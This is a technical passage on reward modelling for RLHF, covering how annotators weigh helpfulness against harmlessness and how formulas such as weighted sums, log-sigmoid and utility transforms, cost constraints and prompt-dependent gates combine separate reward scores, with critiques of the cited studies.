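$$r = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \text{error}$$

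Here, $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{\text{pair}}$ absorbs what the two texts in a pair have in common. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is called the imprint of the feature. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data had an imprint of 2.09 for harmlessness, so a harmless text scored about two points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. An earlier version, trained only on the other data, had a harmlessness imprint of −0.85. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 in the earlier version to 0.81 in the later one.

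The equation has no interaction terms, so each imprint is an average that assumes the effects are additive. This matters for HH-RLHF, which pools its criteria, because a reward model could favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and penalize them in red-teaming, and a single helpfulness imprint would average the two effects. An easy test would be to add the product of helpfulness and harmlessness to the regression. Binary features have no intermediate levels, so a curved effect could not be mistaken for an interaction.

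The result would still describe the reward model, which may differ from the people it learned from. Revel and colleagues found that in 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the annotator's rejected response the higher score. Some of these disagreements may come from bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model matched them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did.

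### How annotators settle conflicts between principles

Pairs in which each response is better on a different criterion show most directly how annotators weigh criteria. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for such pairs in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They had GPT-4o judge which response, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

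They sort the pairs into three kinds. A pair is a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, a conflict if two principles favour different responses, and an indifference if no principle favours either. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs.

For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues look at the comparisons where the two conflict and measure how often annotators choose the response the first principle favors. They call this share the first principle's supremacy over the second. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 comparisons and annotators choose the less harmful response in 70, "avoid harm" has a supremacy of 0.7 over "be helpful". They then fit one priority weight to each principle, using the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses.

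In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle took priority in every conflict. This ranking is unsurprising because their task was to judge harm.

Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on the human labels, and these models ranked the principles in a similar order to the annotators. They ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently. The language models trained against those reward models, when asked to choose between responses, ordered 44% to 71% of pairs differently from the annotators. But the same language models had similar figures before this training, so it is not clear that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

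When the principles favoured one response by consensus, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their definition counts a consensus even when one principle favours a response and the other 20 favour neither. GPT-4o also labelled which response each principle favours, so an annotator whose understanding of cruelty differs from those labels will look arbitrary. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to the model's agreement with itself.

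Annotators could make the trade-off in different ways and still produce a supremacy of 0.7. Perhaps they all use the same fixed weights, and the difference in harm was large enough to decide 70% of the conflicts. Perhaps 70% of the annotators always put harm first. Or each annotator may put harm first in some situations and helpfulness in others. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) favours an account of the last kind, in which annotators have to interpret the principles and decide which takes priority in the case at hand. If that is right, the priority weights are averages over many situations, and the weights in any one situation may be quite different.

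Researchers could test separability on pairs in which one response is more honest and the other more helpful, by comparing annotators' choices when both responses are harmless with their choices when both are harmful. If the same annotators choose the more honest response equally often in both cases, there is no sign that this trade-off depends on harm. If they mostly choose the more helpful response when both are harmless and the more honest one when both are harmful, for similar differences in helpfulness and honesty, their preferences are probably interdependent. GPT-4o's verdicts are not enough for this test, because they record which response follows a principle better, not how well either one follows it. When GPT-4o finds no difference in harm, the two responses could be equally harmless or equally harmful, so someone would also have to label the level of harm in each.

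## Combining separate scores: what each formula assumes and what training shows

A developer with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can pool them to train one reward model, or train a reward model on each and combine the scores with a formula. With pooling, the data determine the balance between the two dimensions. A formula makes that balance explicit, but every formula assumes something about how people trade one dimension for the other.

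### What pooling does to a reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared the two kinds of training on HH-RLHF. From each of six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, they made a reward model for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and a mixed one trained on both sets of comparisons. Three random seeds for each gave 54 reward models. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where each prompt has one good response and one or more worse ones. A reward model is right when it scores the good response highest. Chat and reasoning tasks counted as tests of helpfulness, and safety tasks as tests of harmlessness.

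Their main measure, behavioural retention, is the share of items the mixed model gets right among those that at least one of the two specialized models gets right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks.

That sounds like a heavy loss, but the measure sets a very high standard. Whenever the two specialists disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right, so a mixed model could reach full retention only by siding with the correct specialist every time. Two of the harmlessness tasks come from XSTest, a set of prompts that are either dangerous or merely contain alarming words. The average accuracies were:

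| Reward model | Prompts it should refuse | Prompts it should answer | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Mixed | 86% | 64% | 75% |

The harmlessness model nearly always scores a refusal above an answer, and the helpfulness model nearly always does the reverse. Only the mixed model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt at all reliably, but its retention on these tasks is just 0.86 and 0.68.

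Pooling did cause losses elsewhere. On a set of dangerous requests, the mixed models preferred the refusal 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness models. The mixed models were also less accurate on HH-RLHF's validation comparisons than the two specialists were on average. In the SmolLM2 family, this gap shrank with size, from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. Some of the interference may therefore come from small models having too little capacity for both tasks, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish this.

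To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on helpfulness data in the helpfulness models, and did the same for harmlessness. The two groups overlapped by about 50% (neurons in both groups as a share of neurons in either), compared with 30% for random groups spread over the layers in the same way.

They then switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, switching off the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group of neurons also suppresses the opposite behaviour, but I don't think the results require this conclusion.

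A damaged model moves towards guessing, which raises its accuracy wherever it used to be wrong most of the time. On XSTest, the harmlessness models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on prompts that should be refused and rose from 6% to 33% on prompts that should be answered, so both figures moved towards 50%.

In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one group lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The comparison is a little uneven because, with groups of equal size, a 50% overlap makes the shared set twice as large as either unshared set.

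The last experiment used activation patching, which copies the activations of chosen neurons from a specialist into the mixed model. Each task scored +1 if the two specialists' activations changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were nearly the same, at −0.04 and +0.09. The evidence that the two kinds of training pull the shared neurons in opposite directions therefore comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

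These results come from a single dataset and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. We also can't conclude from them that annotators' preferences are interdependent, because a reward model whose features all respond to both dimensions can still compute a weighted sum. And in HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues never asked a worker to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so the conflict in the mixed models comes from merging two sets of instructions.

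### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest way to combine separate scores is

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)$$

where $r_i(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on dimension $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that dimension. The formula assumes that a point on one dimension is always worth the same number of points on another, however high or low the scores already are.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example that shows what this can lead to. We can attach it to a user who asks about taking sleeping pills with painkillers. A balanced reply beats an acceptable reference reply 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness. A lopsided reply, which gives exact doses for a risky combination, beats the reference 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% of the time on harmlessness. If we set the reference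 reply's scores at zero, the Bradley-Terry scores are:

- balanced reply: 2.2 for helpfulness and 2.2 for harmlessness
- lopsided reply: 4.6 for helpfulness and −0.2 for harmlessness

Both add up to 4.4, so an equally weighted sum rates the replies as equally good. This is a problem partly because Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably people prefer a response. Near-unanimous agreement that the lopsided reply is more helpful can offset disagreement about whether it is dangerous, even if the gain in helpfulness is small and the danger is serious.

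Changing the weights helps with this pair but not in general. Suppose there is also a timid reply, with −0.2 for helpfulness and 4.6 for harmlessness, and that people prefer the balanced reply to both of the others. The balanced reply's scores are halfway between those of the other two, so under any weights its total is the average of theirs and can't be higher than both.

### Making low scores count for more

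People who prefer the balanced reply need not have interdependent preferences. They may just care more about avoiding a low score than about raising a high one, and an additive score can represent that if it first bends each dimension's scale. Wang and colleagues do this with a log-sigmoid transformation:

$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score on dimension $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so each term is the logarithm of the chance that $y$ beats the reference on that dimension. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances. The balanced reply gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lopsided and timid replies both get 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45, so the balanced reply ranks first.

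If we call a response "good" on a dimension when it beats the reference, the product is the chance that the response is good on every dimension at once. The apparent interaction between dimensions disappears when we take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The formula is therefore still additive, so it can't represent a rater who wants detail only in accurate answers.

The transformation also changes how strongly training favors one response over another. In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability of a response by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. With $\gamma = 1$, the plain sum leaves the relative probability of the balanced and lopsided replies unchanged, while the transformed sum multiplies the balanced reply's probability relative to the lopsided one by 1.8. The transformation also shrinks differences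 between high scores. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, the raw score shifts their relative probability by a factor of 10, and the transformed score by a factor of 1.01.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the judgments on different dimensions are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. Suppose half the annotators think the dose in a medical answer is right and half think it is wrong. The first half find the answer both helpful and harmless, and the others find it neither. The true chance that an annotator finds it both helpful and harmless is 50%, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. It would therefore rank this answer below one with independent chances of 60% on each dimension, for which the true chance is only 36%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem can't be solved from separate scores,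 because those scores don't show how the judgments are correlated.

The researchers tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums, with the weight on helpfulness ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both dimensions. The transformed sum won more often than the baseline at every distance from the starting model, and also when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses instead of training further.

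Tuning the baseline's weight makes this a fairer test than most. But success meant being good on both dimensions, which is what the transformed sum is designed to achieve, and the judge was a model trained on HH-RLHF instead of a person. The experiment therefore shows that the method works as designed, but it doesn't establish that people want what it was designed to achieve.

### A transformation from utility theory

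Economists often assume that the first slices of bread are worth much more to a hungry person than later ones. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply the same idea to rewards. In the version they chose for their main experiment, a score $r$ becomes

$$\begin{cases}\ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau\end{cases}$$

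The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score. Gains above it count for less and less, while each point lost below it lowers the transformed score by $\beta$ points. They searched over possible settings and chose $\tau = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and they transformed only the harmlessness score.

The totals for the balanced and lopsided replies depend on which scores we transform:

| Formula | Balanced reply | Lopsided reply |
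|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Utility transformation of harmlessness only | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Utility transformation of both scores | 2.32 | 1.32 |

When only harmlessness is transformed, the lopsided reply scores higher than the balanced one. The logarithm lowers the balanced reply's harmlessness score by a full point, from 2.2 to 1.2, while doubling the lopsided reply's −0.2 lowers its score by only 0.2. Among replies with the same plain sum, the doubling penalty outweighs the logarithm's reduction only when harmlessness falls below about −1. A method meant to discourage harm can therefore favour a mildly harmful response over a safe one.

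In training, the transformation did reduce harm. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the transformed reward and compared it with the same model trained on the plain sum. A language model judged the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the transformed version won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, though, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61% and leaves helpfulness at 52%.

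The penalty for low scores seems to matter more than the logarithm. With only the penalty, the win rates (counting ties as half wins) were 57% for harmlessness and 59% for helpfulness, a slightly higher average. With only the logarithm, helpfulness fell to 27% because the model often avoided answering.

The baseline was also weak. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not try other weights for the plain sum, and the baseline model replied to a request for mindfulness tips with "I'm sorry, I don't understand." Giving helpfulness more weight might have produced some of the same improvement.

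The effect of any curved transformation depends on where the scale's zero lies, which Bradley-Terry fitting does not determine. Moving the zero can put all the responses to a prompt above a threshold and so change how the transformed sum ranks them. Wang and colleagues therefore set a separate reference for each prompt. When they tested helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than no transformation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one threshold for all prompts and consider this more principled and easier to scale. Their results show that a common threshold can work on one dataset. However, such a threshold has no consistent meaning across prompts unless something else has aligned the scores.

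### A limit on harm

A developer may not want to accept harm in exchange for any gain in helpfulness. In 2023, Dai and colleagues used their separate labels to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. They trained the cost model on the safety labels as well as the rankings, so that positive costs mean "harmful" and negative costs mean "safe". Ideally, training would find the most helpful model that never gives a response with a positive cost.

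This ideal rule rejects every unsafe response, however helpful, and ranks safe responses by helpfulness, with no credit for being safer than necessary. Helpfulness therefore matters only among safe responses, which is the same mild dependence as in the guideline that counted helpfulness only when both responses were harmless.

A guarantee for every possible response is hard to enforce, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

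$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. The training algorithm maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When the model is safe enough, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

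At any moment, then, the model is training on a weighted sum, $R - \lambda C$, but the developer sets the acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight $\lambda$.

An average limit permits things that the ideal rule forbids. Suppose a model can give only the balanced reply, with a cost of −2.2, or the lopsided reply, with a cost of 0.2. With no safety margin, and ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, it can give the lopsided reply a share $x$ of the time as long as

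$$0.2x - 2.2(1 - x) \le 0$$

which allows any share up to about 92%. The lopsided reply is more helpful, so the best model under this limit gives it 92% of the time. The occasional very safe reply pays for all the slightly harmful ones. A margin of $d = 1$ would reduce the share to 50%.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model built on Meta's first LLaMA, in three rounds. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These changes reflect the whole programme, not just the constraint, because each round also added new labels and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

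A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the constraint. Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one dimension but worsened the other. With GPT-4 as the judge, the middle values, 1 and 2, did better than the extremes but worse than the adjustable weight.

In theory, some fixed weight should lead to the same final model, because the solution to a constrained problem of this kind also maximizes a weighted sum for the right value of $\lambda$. A finer search around 1 and 2 might therefore have closed the gap. Still, the adjustable weight avoids running seven experiments to find the right value, and changing it during training may help the algorithm reach that model.

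### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety matters more in a reply about sleeping pills than in one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, consider fixed weights too rigid for this reason. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small neural network called a gate then reads the prompt $x$ and chooses the weights:

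$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i(x, y)$$

The weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. If the gate gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 for the question about sleeping pills, the balanced reply scores 2.2 and the lopsided one 1.2. If the replies to an algebra question had the same separate scores and harmlessness had a weight of 0.1, the lopsided reply would score 4.1 and the balanced one 2.2.

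Prompt-dependent weights are not the same as an interaction between dimensions. Take two answers to one prompt that are equally accurate but differ in detail. All the terms except the one for detail cancel, so the difference in reward is

$$g_{\text{detail}}(x)\,\big(r_{\text{detail}}(A) - r_{\text{detail}}(B)\big)$$

The gate sets the weight on detail from the prompt alone, so the weight is the same whether both answers are accurate or both are fabricated. The more detailed answer therefore can't win when both are accurate and lose when both are fabricated. That would require a weight that also depends on the response. The gate could partly compensate by giving detail less weight on questions where language models tend to make things up, but it would then undervalue detail in correct answers to those questions.

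A sum of separate scores can still reflect an interaction if one of the ratings already does. For example, if annotators lower a "helpfulness" rating when an answer is both detailed and wrong, the sum includes that interdependent judgment.

ArmoRM treats length in a similarly uniform way. Most of its ratings rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They choose the multiple so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback. This is a sensible guard against long-windedness, but if people like length in good answers and dislike it in bad ones, a single correction will be too strong for good answers and too weak for bad ones.

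In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1). ArmoRM did worse on easy chat (96.9 against 99.4). On safety, where the argument for flexible weights is most natural, it scored 92.2 against 87.8.

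These results support the design as a whole, but they don't show how much the gate contributes. ArmoRM learned from rating datasets as well as preference comparisons, and the published results don't include a version with the same 19 ratings and fixed weights.

### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, choose weights without further training. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 140,000 responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They compared each rule's accuracy in predicting human choices with the entropy of its ratings. Entropy, $H$, is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

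ENCORE therefore gives each rule the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strongly the formula penalizes entropy. The result is an ordinary weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt, so it makes all the assumptions of one. It also assumes that a rule with concentrated ratings deserves more influence.

Under this weighting, a rule that gives every response 5 out of 5 gets the largest possible weight because its entropy is zero, even though it can't distinguish between responses. A rule that correctly sorts responses into five equally common levels has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, and gets only 45% as much weight. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight anyway, but the proof applies only to rules that don't rate the better response higher than the worse one. A perfectly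 accurate rule can also have high entropy if it uses all its ratings equally often.

The strong correlations between entropy and accuracy may thus be specific to these ten rules. The language model could give arbitrary ratings on a rule that seldom applies to a prompt, which would raise the rule's entropy and lower its accuracy. Entropy would then be a useful, easily computed guide to which ratings are reliable, but it doesn't measure how much people care about a rule. Li and colleagues report that ENCORE, with an 8-billion-parameter model, outperformed equal weights, random weights and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench's safety tasks.

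If harmlessness ratings had an entropy of 0.5 and helpfulness ratings 1.5, harmlessness would get a weight of 0.62 and the balanced reply would beat the lopsided one. If the entropies were swapped, the lopsided reply would win, even though nobody's view of the two replies had changed.

### Comparing responses criterion by criterion

Rubric systems can avoid fixed scores altogether. In the Open Rubric System, which Jia and colleagues published in 2026, a language model first lists the important differences between two responses and then writes criteria, each with a weight, for that particular pair. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The overall result is

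$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This weighted average can represent interdependent preferences because its criteria and weights depend on both responses. If both answers are accurate, the language model can write a criterion that rewards detail, and if both are fabricated, one that penalizes invented detail. A formula with fixed criteria would need an explicit interaction term to do this.

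But a verdict can't go beyond 2 in either direction, so a catastrophic difference in safety counts no more than a large one. If the lopsided reply is much better on three criteria, such as clarity, completeness and tone, and much worse on safety, equal weights give it (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1 and it wins. Jia and colleagues guard against this with a master set of instructions specifying which failures are non-negotiable, so the outcome depends on how well the language model follows them.

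Since every pair can have different criteria, the verdicts can also form a cycle. For training, the system compares each response in a group with one member of the group, drawn at random, and uses the result as the reward. If there is a cycle, a response's reward relative to the others can depend on the draw.

Jia and colleagues report that the system outperformed open scalar reward models on four benchmarks and produced steady gains when it replaced a scalar reward model in training. The judge was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, so the comparison also reflects a large model's ability to reason about each pair.

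### The case for keeping one overall judgment

Separate ratings can leave out how an annotator judges the combination. An annotator who always wants detail and one who wants it only in accurate answers can give the four answers about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge identical ratings for detail and accuracy. Any formula then gives both annotators the same rewards. But if they are asked which of the two fabricated answers is better overall, the first chooses the more detailed one and the second chooses the other. A reward model trained on the second annotator's choices can learn to reward detail in accurate answers and penalize it in fabricated ones.

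A developer could add an interaction term for detail and accuracy, but only after learning that the interaction exists. If annotators give overall judgments instead, they don't have to know the theory, and the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which dimensions depend on each other. But the reward model has to be trained on enough of the relevant pairs, and the annotators have to notice the fabrication.

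Methods that start from separate scores often use people's choices between whole responses to decide how to combine those scores. ArmoRM's gate learned its weights from ten datasets of ordinary pairwise comparisons. Jia and colleagues refined their general instructions by checking the verdicts against about 2,000 overall human preferences.

The best direct evidence against overall judgments comes from Dai and colleagues, who trained a model on single overall labels for their first-round responses. Helpfulness improved markedly, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels and the constraint. This is a good reason to separate the labels if the developer has already decided how much harm is acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the overall labels misrepresented the annotators, who may have given helpfulness more weight than the researchers wanted. The two models differed in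 training method as well as labels, so a model trained on separate labels with a fixed weight would have been a closer comparison.

Overall judgments pose a harder problem when annotators weigh the dimensions differently. A reward model trained on their pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, and nobody can tell from the labels whose weights prevailed. With an explicit formula, people can see the weights and argue about them, but the formula can still be wrong about every annotator. For example, if every annotator wanted detail only in accurate answers, a weighted sum of detail and accuracy would be wrong about all of them.
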